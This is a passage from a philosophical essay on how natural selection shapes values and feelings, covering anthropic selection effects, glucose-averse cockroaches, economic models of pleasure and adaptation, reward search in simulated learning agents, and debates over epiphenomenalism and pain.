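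Sober has defended his view, but the fine-tuning dispute has a complication that the firing squad case doesn't. The prisoner can remember expecting to die, whereas nobody can remember a time before knowing that the universe permits life. To judge how surprising suitable constants were, we have to imagine a reasoner who doesn't yet know they are suitable, and the philosopher Bradley Monton points out that such a reasoner would have to be unaware of being alive. Roger White and John Roberts avoid this problem by taking the existence of life as known and treating physicists' discovery that life needs such exact conditions as the new evidence. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* (Fumagalli, 2025) takes the same approach, arguing that scientists could have discovered that a wide range of constants would permit life and were surprised to find that only a narrow range would. Weisberg,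 who sided against Sober on the firing squad, objects that once we know life exists, learning that it required exact conditions tells us nothing more about where those conditions came from.

It remains open whether fine-tuning calls for a designer, many universes, or no explanation. But Leslie's prisoner example shows that a success can be informative even when we could not have observed anything else, and that it is uninformative only when it was equally likely on both hypotheses.

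### Surviving and approving

Approving of one's own values differs in an important way from surviving a firing squad, though both could be treated as selection effects of this kind. One could otherwise argue that if the prisoner's survival needs an explanation even though he could not have observed its absence, people's approval of their values may need one too.

If the marksmen in the firing-squad example had aimed properly, the prisoner would not have survived to be surprised. Evolving different values need not remove the observer in this way. If evolution had produced a species that loved duels, many of its members would still be alive to wonder at their values. They would judge those values by a different standard from ours, but they would also approve of them.

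The prisoner's story can be altered to match self-approval. Suppose that after every execution the prison governor announces that the squad performed exactly as intended, whether the prisoner was shot or every marksman missed. A clerk in a distant office would be alive to hear the announcement in either case, but she learns nothing from it about what the marksmen intended, because the governor would have made it anyway. The prisoner's survival, by contrast, is informative even though he could not have observed the alternative. Self-approval is like the announcement, so the firing squad example gives no reason to treat it as evidence. The likelihood ratio for self-approval stays at 1, or a little above 1 if some species reject their own values.

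A species with no interest in food or mates would have died out before any of its members could reflect on their values. Every observer will therefore find that its species' values were compatible with surviving for a long time. But a great many different values meet that condition, including those of the lions and social insects in Street's examples, and the condition does not favor human values over the others.

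Fine-tuning and approval are more closely parallel when we ask which improbable outcomes need an explanation. Improbability alone isn't enough, since every order of a shuffled pack of cards is improbable. Leslie thought that fine-tuning differs because reasonable explanations for it are available. Fumagalli asks the reader to imagine a monkey at a typewriter that produces the whole first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, 5,020 letters without a mistake. The canto is as probable as any other string of that length typed at random. It calls for an explanation because some other hypothesis, such as a person tampering with the typewriter, would make it far more probable. Most strings of gibberish have no such hypothesis available.

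If a monkey at a typewriter happened to type a canto by Dante, the match would be striking because Dante wrote the canto centuries earlier, so the standard did not depend on what the monkey typed.

It is less clear that such a standard exists when the outcome is life. The philosopher Cory Juhl remarked that a pebble in somebody's garden also depends on a vast number of independent facts, and nobody argues from the pebble to a designer. Fumagalli answers that a universe with intelligent life matters in a way that a pebble does not. Critics reply that this presupposes that intelligent life is special. In 1987, the philosopher of physics John Earman mocked the idea by imagining mud worms that marvel at how precisely the heat conductivity of mud suits them. Physical conditions can be exact, and the mud really does suit the worms, but they think this is the most important fact about the universe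 because they are worms.

The same joke applies to someone who marvels that evolution arrived at compassion. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has likened the realist's problem about evolved values to fine-tuning. That comparison works only if objective value plays the role of Dante's text, as a standard that existed before evolution and does not depend on it.

### Reading the evolutionary record

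Some people are confident about the future because evolution has gone from simple self-copying molecules to creatures that write music and look after the sick. They think a process with that record can probably be left to itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against this optimism in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Even if evolution usually stalled at bacteria or wiped out its more complex products, all observers would find that it had produced observers on their own planet. Earth's evolutionary record is therefore a poor guide to where evolution usually leads. It is a worse guide to the future, because the existence of observers now doesn't guarantee that there will be any later. Similarly, all of a living person's ancestors had children, but many living people will have none. Bostrom describes futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation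 while eliminating everything that people care about.

People's approval of their own values makes the optimist's record look even better. Any history that observers look back on must have produced observers, and because they judge it by their own values, it looks like progress wherever it led.

This argument seems to conflict with the firing squad case. If a prisoner can infer something from having survived, it seems that humans should be able to infer from having evolved that evolution tends to produce creatures like them. Whether they can depends largely on how many attempts there were. Suppose that there are a trillion suitable planets. On one hypothesis, evolution leads to intelligence on half of them, and on the other, it does so on one in a billion, which is still about a thousand planets. If the evidence is that intelligence evolved *somewhere*, it favours neither hypothesis, because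 both make that practically certain. If the evidence is that intelligence evolved *on this planet*, the first hypothesis makes it 500 million times as probable as the second does, and humans can draw an inference like the prisoner's. Philosophers have not settled which of these better describes what humans know.

Shulman and Bostrom met the same difficulty in an argument about artificial intelligence. Several authors had reasoned that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom replied that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however hard it was to evolve. They found that how much of the argument can be saved depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. But they also looked for evidence that this selection effect doesn't influence, including the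 timing of events in Earth's history and cases of convergent evolution, where separate lineages evolved similar traits.

Convergent evolution helps because an observer's existence guarantees only the history of its own lineage. Humans were bound to find that their own ancestors became clever, but not that birds or octopuses did, so clever birds and octopuses are better evidence about how easily cleverness evolves. They are evidence only about the steps that the lineages took separately. If the difficult step was producing an animal with nerve cells, the common ancestor had already taken it, and its descendants give no further information about how lucky that was. Likewise, if many animals have pleasure and pain because they inherited them from one early animal, they count as a single case.

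## How natural selection makes animals like, dislike and care

Natural selection can shape what an animal approaches and avoids, just as it shapes legs or fur. Animals that can learn then extend an inherited like or dislike to things their ancestors never met. The German cockroach is an unusually complete example because much of this happened in human kitchens within the last forty years.

### Cockroaches that find sugar bitter

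Since the mid-1980s, pest controllers have killed German cockroaches with baits that mix an insecticide with glucose, fructose and other foods that cockroaches like. In 1989, researchers collected cockroaches in Florida that would not eat the bait. The insects were rejecting the glucose, which most cockroaches eat eagerly.

Glucose-averse cockroaches pass the dislike on to their offspring, and a single gene seems to be mainly responsible. The review *Glucose aversion* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024) reports that when pure-bred glucose-averse cockroaches mated with ordinary ones, all the offspring avoided glucose. When those offspring mated with each other, three quarters of the next generation avoided it and one quarter ate it, which is the usual pattern for a dominant gene.

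A cockroach tastes with tiny hairs on its mouthparts. Each hair contains several taste cells, including one that responds to sugars and prompts the insect to eat, and one that responds to bitter substances and prompts it to stop. In *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013) touched hairs from ordinary and glucose-averse cockroaches with ten substances and recorded the cells' electrical activity. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose stimulated the sugar cell but not the bitter cell. In glucose-averse cockroaches, it also stimulated the bitter cell, as caffeine does, and the sugar cell responded less strongly than usual.

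The averse strain came from Florida insects whose descendants researchers had crossed with the ordinary strain for eight generations, so the two strains should have differed in little besides this trait. Both strains reacted to fructose in much the same way, and the same was true of caffeine. Adding glucose to a fructose solution made ordinary cockroaches more willing to drink it and averse ones less willing. The team also tested 19 other populations, mostly from Puerto Rico, Russia and North Carolina, and found some averse insects in seven of them.

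Cockroaches that dislike glucose grow and reproduce more slowly than ordinary ones where there is no bait, because glucose is good food. They do better only where the glucose comes with poison, because the ordinary cockroaches eat it and die.

Cockroaches that dislike glucose can also learn to avoid smells that come with it. In experiments with chocolate and vanilla smells, they learned to avoid even a smell they had been drawn to from birth, and they remembered this for at least three days. They may therefore avoid a bait with a smell they associate with glucose, even if the bait contains none.

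The dislike also covers all glucose, not just the poisoned kind. A male cockroach courts a female with a sugary secretion, and she has to feed on it long enough for them to mate. Averse females often stop early, because their saliva turns some of the other sugars in the secretion into glucose. When researchers gave averse females only one possible partner, about 50% mated with an ordinary male and over 60% with an averse one. More than 70% of ordinary females mated, whichever kind of male they were given. Averse males have since evolved a secretion that contains less glucose.

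Nobody knows how the trait began. Wada-Katsumata and Schal mention a suggestion that it is much older than the baits and first protected cockroaches against plant toxins that contain glucose. The evidence about how it spread is better, because earlier researchers found bait avoidance only in populations with a history of poisoned baits.

### People born without pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain. In many of them, a mutation has disabled a channel that pain-sensing nerve cells need in order to fire, so the cells don't signal injuries. Small children with the condition often bite their tongues and lips badly. They rest their hands on hot surfaces without noticing, and they walk on broken bones until an adult notices a limp or swelling.

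People who can't feel pain learn as they grow up that fire burns and that a sprained ankle needs rest. This knowledge helps, but it is a poor substitute for pain. Most people shift their weight in a chair or ease off a sore foot many times a day without thinking about it, but someone who can't feel pain has to remember to.

These cases are rare and come from a world with hospitals, so we can't tell from them how many descendants such a person would have left a hundred thousand years ago, though it is hard to believe it would have been as many as other people. The cases also suggest why pain would be worth having even for an animal clever enough to understand injury, a question economists have since treated mathematically.

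### Why animals don't simply want descendants

A cockroach can avoid glucose without knowing about insecticide, and a child can pull her hand off a hot stove without thinking about her future descendants. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why selection produced animals like this. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, so it might seem simplest for it to produce animals that want to spread their genes and work out how to do it.

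Such an animal would do better than people do by the standard of fitness. It would eat even if it felt no hunger, because it would know that starving animals have no young. It would give up sweets as soon as they began to harm its chances of reproducing, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception.

Part of Yudkowsky's answer is that brains that learn from reward are far older than brains that can plan. An animal that could not foresee winter could still find fat delicious, which made it more likely to live until spring. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. This was a much smaller change than replacing all their existing wants with a single new one.

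Inclusive fitness is biologists' full measure of reproductive success, counting an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. No human had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century, which is part of the reason humans did not evolve to care about it. Selection can only favour differences that exist. If none of our ancestors ever thought about inclusive fitness, none of them can have cared about it more than others did, so there was no difference for selection to favour.

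Even an animal that had the concept would have found it hard to learn from results. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. The birth also comes nine months later, which makes it hard to discover from experience where children come from. Learning which foods make for healthy children would be harder still, because an animal has only a handful of births in its life, whereas a sweet taste provides feedback within a second, many times a day.

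Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied this kind of learning as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. In economics, a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Robson found that individuals who score outcomes by the expected number of offspring can adapt quickly to any set of machines. They need only a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. On this account, the scoring is inborn, and the animal learns what scores well where it lives.

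Inborn knowledge is also difficult to evolve. A slightly stronger liking for carrots may take only a small genetic change, and selection can favour that change however many steps lead from carrots to healthy children. An animal born knowing about vitamin A and everything it does in the body would need a great many genetic changes that fit together. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that even today's rather basic knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages.

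### Pleasure as a correction

Samuelson and Swinkels built a model that shows exactly when a taste for food is worth having. A forager finds something edible and can eat it or leave it. If she eats it, she survives to reproduce with probability p, and if she leaves it, with probability q. She has to estimate both. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to her, and eating gives her an extra amount of pleasure, y. She therefore eats when

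y + (her estimate of p) − (her estimate of q) > 0.

If she makes perfect use of her information, her chance of survival is highest when y is zero. She will already eat whenever eating improves her prospects, so pleasure could only lead her to eat when eating doesn't. If her estimates are flawed, she will usually do better with some other y. The best value makes her undecided exactly when a perfect reasoner with the same information would be.

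In one example, p varies evenly between 0 and 1 from one occasion to the next, and the forager always judges it correctly. Her chance of surviving without the food is always one in three, but her estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. If she takes no pleasure in eating, she survives half the time. The best level of pleasure, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. With perfect knowledge she would survive about 55.6% of the time, so pleasure makes up for less than half of the survival chance she loses through ignorance.

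Hanson expected selection to produce beliefs and values that together make an animal behave roughly as if it wanted descendants. In this model, values make up for errors in belief, so how strongly an animal wants something need not match how important it is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate desire for courtship. If an animal's judgement on some matter is nearly worthless, the urge should be almost irresistible. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking and coughing after swallowing water the wrong way as examples, since nobody can put off either for long.

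They explain temptation in a similar way. Suppose the habits of game animals changed often, in ways a hunter could observe, while the risk of famine stayed much the same for thousands of years. A hunter who thought today's hunt was too dangerous was probably right. If he thought he could safely leave a cooked steak uneaten because food had been plentiful for years, he was more likely to be wrong. He would do best if he felt miserable leaving a steak in front of him uneaten, but not when he left an animal unhunted. A person today may have no trouble leaving cashews in the pantry but suffer if she has to look at a bowl of them. On this model, such conflicts would have been useful to the hunter too, although people often attribute them to old instincts in a modern world.

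### Why happiness fades

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) used a different limitation to explain why people get used to good fortune. Their 2005 draft compares selection to an employer who designs a bonus scheme. The worker is a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. How much she finds depends on what she chooses to do and on luck, and her happiness depends on how much she finds. She picks the option with the highest expected happiness.

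Her happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, because a finite brain can produce only so much of it. The model sets these levels at 1 and 0. She also can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount. The problem is to find the link between fruit and happiness that makes her confuse the best option with as few worse ones as possible.

Suppose a good route yields 50 pieces of fruit on average and a slightly worse one yields 48, with both typically varying by about 10 either way. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the routes would differ in expected happiness by only 0.02. Suppose instead that she is fully happy with 49 pieces or more and completely unhappy with fewer. If the variation follows a bell curve, she will reach 49 about 54% of the time on the good route and about 46% on the other. The difference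 in expected happiness is now 0.08, four times as large, so she is much more likely to notice it.

Rayo and Becker prove that a step of this kind is the best possible arrangement. The difference in expected happiness between the best option and a slightly worse one is

∫ V(y) × [f(y | best) − f(y | worse)] dy,

where V(y) is the happiness that an amount of fruit y brings and f is the probability density of that amount under each option. To make the total as large as possible, V should be 1 wherever the best option makes y more likely than the worse one does, and 0 everywhere else. In their model the two curves cross only once, so there is a single threshold. As her power to tell options apart improves, the threshold approaches the amount that she should expect if she chooses well. She is then happy when she does at least as well as expected.

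A fixed threshold would stop working when conditions changed. If a good season raised the yields of the two routes to 80 and 78, she would find more than 49 pieces almost every time on either route. The difference in expected happiness would fall to about 0.001, too small to give her a useful preference between them. The threshold would have to rise to about 79 to remain useful, and she would then be no happier, on average, than in the poor season.

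When conditions drift from one period to the next, the best threshold can be last period's result, so she is happy only if she has improved on it. If luck affects a whole group at once, the others' results are informative too, and her happiness should depend on whether she did better than they did. When both are true, her happiness in the model depends on how her own improvement compares with the average improvement of her peers. So a neighbour who has recently become richer should bother her more than one who has always been richer.

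An agent who understood all this might gather less fruit today to lower tomorrow's threshold and enjoy passing it. Rayo and Becker suggest that people don't do this partly because they fail to foresee how far they will adapt, a failure psychologists have often found. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this failure may be useful. People tend to base their choices on overestimates of how satisfied they will be, and an agent who predicted her satisfaction correctly could make worse choices over time.

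The sharp step comes partly from simple assumptions. If very high and very low happiness strained the body, Rayo and Becker would get a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The two limits matter more than the step, and Rayo and Becker assume them without measuring them. Their model also describes only where mutation and selection would lead in a stable environment, not the process itself.

### A search through thousands of rewards

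In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied this question using simulated animals. The animals used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The researchers defined fitness separately from reward and had a computer search for the reward that made the animals fittest.

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The food and water changed corners between simulated lives, so each agent had to learn where they were.

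The search covered 3,240 reward functions, which assigned values to the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The best one punished an agent by 0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, but by 0.01 for being only hungry. Agents with this reward learned to go back and forth between food and water, and they achieved higher fitness than agents whose reward was based only on whether they were fed. Every reward function that did better than the best of those fitness-based rewards made thirst unpleasant for a hungry agent. When the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, agents spent their time drinking and ate too little.

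A second experiment tested 54,000 reward functions. The food was inside two boxes, and an agent had to eat it on the step after opening a box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes. Its agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looked like play, and were ready to eat as soon as the food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had no reward to learn from until then.

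The agents had only one life each in which to learn, so they did better when their reward already included some of the lessons that held in every life, such as the usefulness of water. With unlimited time, a learner of this kind would eventually find the best way to obtain any reward, and rewarding fitness directly might do no harm.

This was an exhaustive computer search, so nothing evolved. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) later brought the method closer to natural selection. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent and learn from it during their lives. Nobody scores them, and their births and deaths depend on their age and energy, so rewards that help a population grow should spread.

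*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) takes the opposite approach, proposing experiments in which fitness itself is the reward. Under one of its three schemes, an agent gains a point for every newborn and loses one for every death, with each point weighted by how closely the other agent's genes resemble its own. This is possible in a simulation because the computer can count births and compare genomes for the agent. No animal has ever had such a count, so even if the agents thrive, this would not show that proxies were unnecessary in nature.

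### Guesses about ancestors

A model can show that a want would have been useful under certain conditions, but not that those conditions existed. In the example of the hunter's steak, if the risk of famine had changed quickly and the habits of game had stayed the same, the same reasoning would have favoured a different pattern of temptation. Samuelson and Swinkels ask the reader to suppose the conditions that fit the behaviour they want to explain. Vromen (2003) made a related complaint in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, arguing that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research and that taking those ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

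The evidence that natural selection produced the cockroaches' dislike is much stronger. Researchers have crossed the two strains and found that the offspring inherit the dislike. They have identified the taste cells responsible, and they know that baits kill the cockroaches that lack the dislike. They can also compare populations with and without a history of baits. Nobody has evidence like this for the suggestion that people enjoy flowers because flowers once marked fertile land.

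Most explanations of human wants lie somewhere between these two. Rayo and Becker note that people in every known culture, including young children, get used to their circumstances and compare themselves with their peers. This suggests that the tendencies are inborn, but an inborn trait can be a side effect of something else. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry that carries oxygen, and the colour itself may never have helped anyone. Happiness might fade for a similar reason, perhaps because nerve cells respond less and less to anything constant. The prediction about neighbours who have always been richer is valuable because researchers could test it and it goes beyond what was already known about happiness.

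### What a lifetime of learning explains

Genes affect what people value only by helping to build brains, which then learn from experience. One can therefore object that selection explains little about particular human values. For example, a woman who grew up with an affectionate dog might love dogs and hate the idea of a world without them. If we knew how her brain learns, what it finds rewarding and everything that had happened to her, we would learn nothing more about why she loves dogs from the evolutionary history of her species.

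The evidence about learning is also much better than the evidence about evolution. Billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains in very different surroundings, and psychologists can study them, whereas humans evolved only once, under conditions that nobody can now observe in detail.

People don't simply value whatever rewards them. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family. They learned to love their families partly because family life was rewarding, but they came to love the people themselves. Values can therefore diverge from rewards within a lifetime, much as a taste for sugar stopped promoting fitness when sugar became cheap.

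The objection is largely right about why people differ from one another, but less convincing about what they have in common. A snake with human intelligence that grew up in a human family and went to school with the children would have many of the same experiences as they did. But it would probably come to care about different things, because different things would reward it. Similarly, a gene explains why one strain of the cockroaches dislikes glucose, while training explains why a cockroach of that strain avoids the smell of vanilla.

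Some values are hard to explain by natural selection alone or by learning from rewards alone. Some people care a great deal about what will happen to humanity in ten thousand years. They can't have learned this by being rewarded for good results, since they will never see any, and it is hard to see how such concern would have helped their ancestors have more children. They mostly got the idea from other people, after humans had spent thousands of years arguing about what matters and teaching their conclusions to their children.

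## Why what feels good is mostly what helped ancestors survive

When glucose touches the mouthparts of a glucose-averse cockroach, its bitter-sensing cells fire and it stops eating. We can explain this behaviour without knowing whether glucose tastes nasty to the cockroach, or tastes of anything at all. People, however, know from experience that burns hurt and that food is pleasant when they're hungry. But natural selection acts only on what animals do, so it isn't obvious how it could have made harmful things feel bad and helpful things feel good.

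In much of life, how something feels matches whether it helps or harms survival. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James listed starvation, suffocation, lack of sleep, burns, wounds and poison as things that feel bad, and a full stomach, rest after fatigue and a sound skin as things that feel good. He acknowledged exceptions, such as the pleasure many people take in getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal. He cited the physiologist Fick's remark that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it from birth or be able to drink it safely.

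The desperate urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, which happens whenever somebody drowns or chokes. A worker who climbs into a tank full of nitrogen keeps exhaling carbon dioxide, so she may pass out from lack of oxygen without ever feeling short of breath. This is what we would expect if selection shaped the feeling, because our ancestors often encountered water but hardly ever encountered pure nitrogen.

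### If feelings did nothing

James was arguing against what he called the automaton theory, which the biologist Thomas Huxley had made famous. On this theory, the nervous system alone produces behavior, and feelings accompany its activity without affecting it. Huxley compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which has no influence on the engine. Philosophers now call the theory epiphenomenalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to nineteenth-century medicine, where an epiphenomenon was a symptom that accompanied a disease without helping to cause it.

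The theory has odd consequences. A complete account of Shakespeare's nerves and surroundings would explain every mark on the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning his thoughts. A woman's pain would not cause her tears or even her sorrow, because one brain event would cause the next and each would produce its own feeling. James found it inconceivable that consciousness should have nothing to do with the events it accompanies so closely. Yet as a medical student in 1869 he had begun an essay supporting the theory, but gave it up when he saw that he had no proof.

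William James's best-known argument against the view that feelings have no effects involves an imaginary animal that enjoys suffocating. If the pleasure could make the animal keep its head under water, it would live for only four or five minutes. Herbert Spencer had already suggested that natural selection removed such animals, but James saw that this works only if pleasure affects behaviour. If it doesn't, an animal could enjoy suffocating and still pull its head out of the water, so selection would not remove it. Burning might then have felt delightful and breathing agonising. Since burning hurts and breathing doesn't, James concluded that feelings have effects.

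The philosopher Karl Popper later gave a simpler version, arguing that if epiphenomenalism were true, consciousness would be useless and so could not have evolved. Hedda Hassel Mørch points out in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* that this fails because useless traits often evolve as by-products of useful ones, as the redness of blood probably did. James's version is harder to answer because he starts from a match between feelings and what is good for an animal, and there is no obvious reason why a by-product would show such a match.

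He also noticed that consciousness fades when an action becomes a habit and is "agonizingly intense" before a dangerous leap, as if its function were to help an undecided brain. This is weaker evidence, because an epiphenomenalist can say that an undecided brain is more active than one following a habit, and that the extra activity produces the extra experience.

### Feelings that follow by law

Epiphenomenalists also have a reply to the main argument. Suppose that a brain state, A, makes an animal pull away from things. Selection favours animals in which fire causes A. If a law of nature links A to unpleasantness, fire will hurt, even though the pain has no effect on what the animal does.

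One can then ask why the law attaches unpleasantness rather than delight to A. William Robinson, a defender of epiphenomenalism, and Joseph Corabi, who had earlier taken James's side against him, came to think that the rival views face much the same question. Interactionists, who believe that feelings are not physical but affect the brain, need a law by which unpleasant feelings cause avoidance, but nothing in interactionism rules out a law by which they cause approach. Physicalists, who believe that feelings are physical states, need unpleasantness to be identical with a state that causes avoidance, and physicalism alone gives no reason to expect that either.

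Suppose each view allows only two possible laws, each equally likely. If feelings have effects, then either unpleasant feelings cause avoidance and pleasant ones approach, or the reverse. Selection will make burns produce whichever feeling causes avoidance, so the probability that burns hurt is 1/2. If feelings have no effects, the law attaches either unpleasantness or pleasure to state A, and the probability that burns hurt is again 1/2. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the fact that burns hurt favours neither view. Mørch mentions further possibilities, such as pain that accompanies harmless events like seeing colours, and these would lower the probability on both views.

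Either side can raise the probability to 1 by adding the right law to its theory, but it is then assuming what needed explaining.

Some of the force of James's argument comes from imagining the laws as a long list, with one for burning, another for breathing and so on. If ten kinds of harm each had a separate law with an even chance of going the right way, all ten would do so only once in 1,024 times. If a single law covers everything an animal avoids, the chance is one half. The size of the coincidence depends much more on how many independent laws there are than on whether feelings have effects, since epiphenomenalists can propose a single law and their opponents may turn out to need ten.

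William Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, nevertheless calls the argument formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain the match or show that their rivals can't. Corabi had complained that the argument's evidence is too vague, and wanted evidence of the form "this exact type of cut produces this exact feeling and this exact movement". Robinson answers that only the general pattern needs explaining, because selection would never predict anything so precise. Once a cut hurts enough to make an animal pull away, selection puts little further pressure on exactly how it hurts.

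### The same behaviour with the opposite feelings

If feelings have effects, whether an animal survives a fire depends on both how fire feels to it and what that feeling makes it do.

| | Burning feels unpleasant | Burning feels pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant feelings cause avoidance and pleasant ones approach | It leaves the fire and lives | It stays and dies |
| Unpleasant feelings cause approach and pleasant ones avoidance | It stays and dies | It leaves the fire and lives |

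Selection removes the animals that stay in the fire, whichever row describes the world. But if the bottom row describes it, selection can't make the top row true instead, because animals inherit genes, and genes can't change the laws of nature.

A woman in the bottom right-hand corner would feel agony when she bit into a ripe peach, and the agony would make her take another bite. If she touched a hot stove, she would pull her hand away because it felt delightful. She would eat well, avoid injury and raise as many children as anyone else. Talking is also behaviour, so she would presumably tell her friends that the peach was delicious.

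The philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett use the term psychophysical harmony for what an article on their work in Premier Unbelievable, a Christian media outlet, describes as a striking coincidence by which mind and body correlate in advantageous ways. Bradford Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, agrees with them that evolution is the wrong kind of explanation for it. Selection can explain which events produce which feelings, given what feelings cause, but it can't explain why feelings cause what they do.

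Saad shows that the harmony extends across both pain and perception. People work harder to escape a severe pain than a mild one. Someone who seems to see a treasure chest judges that there is one, and tries to open it if she is looking for treasure. In each case, people tend to do or think what their experience gives them a reason to do or think. Whether pain is also bad independently of anyone's attitudes is a separate question, and Saad thinks a similar but less striking puzzle would remain even if nothing were good or bad.

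Yudkowsky's answer to people who feel lucky to have human values doesn't work here, because it only shows that creatures with other values would have approved of those too. The woman with the peach might say she is lucky, but she would still be in agony. Mørch points out that a selection effect doesn't help either, because creatures with mismatched feelings would be alive, conscious and able to observe the mismatch. Biology therefore leaves part of the third match unexplained.

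### Tying the feeling to the behaviour

Functionalists would deny that the woman with the peach is possible, because they define a mental state by the role it plays in a creature's life. In its simplest form, functionalism holds that pain just is the state that makes a creature avoid things. The woman looks forward to peaches, eats them eagerly and is sorry when they run out. A functionalist will say that she is enjoying them, and that calling her state agony adds nothing. If that is right, the match between how a state feels and what it makes a creature do is not a coincidence, because the feeling is not separate from the role.

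Some functionalists think this is true by definition. Mørch objects that if it were, anyone who understood the word "pain" should find it no more puzzling than the fact that bachelors are unmarried. Yet people do find it puzzling, and they seem able to think about how pain feels without thinking about what it does.

Most physicalists today hold instead that scientists must discover what pain is, as they discovered that water is H2O. Such an identity is necessarily true, but nobody could have predicted it by reasoning alone. So before the discovery, for all anyone knew, the state that causes avoidance was as likely as not to be pleasure. Mørch compares this view to the theory that everything in history happened necessarily. That theory makes every event certain but doesn't help anyone predict any of them, and it would be strange to count every event as evidence for it.

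Physicalists can answer that identities don't need explaining, just as there is no need to explain why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Their critics reply that, unlike the identity of Twain and Clemens, the identity of a feeling with a pattern of nerve activity is still puzzling once people know the facts. Many physicalists accept that they need to explain why it seems so puzzling, and they look for an explanation in the special way that people think about their own experiences.

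Saad raises a different objection. Even if human pain is essentially a state that drives avoidance, we can conceive of other feelings with no such connection to behaviour, and he asks why the world contains the kind that has it. A functionalist may reply that the other kinds are impossible, but Saad then asks why. This is a demanding question, since every theory of what something is has to stop explaining at some point. If functionalism is true, it removes more of the coincidence than any other answer does. Its main drawback is that it has to deny that the woman in the example is possible, even though she seems so easy to imagine.

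Mørch's own answer also rules out this case, for a different reason. She proposes that pain makes creatures try to avoid it simply because of how it feels, with no separate law needed to connect the feeling with the behaviour. Her example is Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and knows nothing about what it makes people do. Doctors cure her, and she then steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that she and anyone else who felt it would try to make it stop, unless they had some other motive. By contrast, nobody could tell how fast a stone will fall from how it feels in the hand.

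On this view, the single principle that experiences act through how they feel explains the whole match. Given how pain and pleasure feel, the world must be in the top row of the table, and there selection links pleasure mostly to what helped ancestors survive and pain mostly to what harmed them.

Maya's confidence may come from an inborn association between pain and avoidance, which would have been useful to her ancestors. Mørch replies that no other inborn expectation makes the opposite inconceivable. For example, people expect objects to affect only what they touch, but they can imagine objects acting at a distance. They can also imagine pain leading to approach if some outside law makes it do so, but not, she says, through its painfulness alone. This reply depends heavily on people's judgments about what they can and can't imagine, and such judgments have been wrong before.

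Mørch's view has other drawbacks. It predicts only that a creature in pain will try to escape, and she concedes that the creature's body might do something else. She restricts the claim to ordinary pain, because some patients report pain that doesn't bother them. The most serious problem is that physics doesn't seem to describe anything that acts because of how it feels. If experiences move matter from outside physics, they either break physical laws or produce effects that already have physical causes. Mørch responds by adopting Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, which holds that physics describes only what things do, and that the things doing it are experiences or something like them. Many philosophers would be reluctant to accept that theory in order to explain why burns hurt.

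### "Wanting" and "liking" in rats

Functionalists and Mørch both link how an experience feels to what it makes an animal do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has studied a similar link in rats. To separate pleasure from pursuit, he used the rats' facial reactions as a sign of pleasure, since these don't depend on the animal working to get anything. When an experimenter drips sugar water into a rat's mouth through a fine tube, the rat licks its lips. Bitter quinine makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies react to the two tastes in similar ways.

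Berridge calls the process behind the pleased reactions "liking" and the process behind pursuit "wanting". He uses quotation marks to show that neither term implies the animal is aware of anything.

In 1989, he and his colleagues reported using a toxin to destroy most of the brain cells that release dopamine in rats. At the time, many researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produced pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, even with food in front of them. Yet when sugar water reached their tongues, they licked their lips much as other rats did. In a later experiment, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain could still learn to dislike a taste that had made them ill.

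Berridge's group also found the opposite result in mice with a mutation that left more dopamine than usual between brain cells. These mice ran more directly towards a sweet reward and paused less on the way than ordinary mice, but their faces showed no more "liking" when they got it. In an earlier experiment, an electric current in one part of the brain made rats eat. While the current was on, the rats showed no more pleasure in response to sugar than before and, if anything, more disgust.

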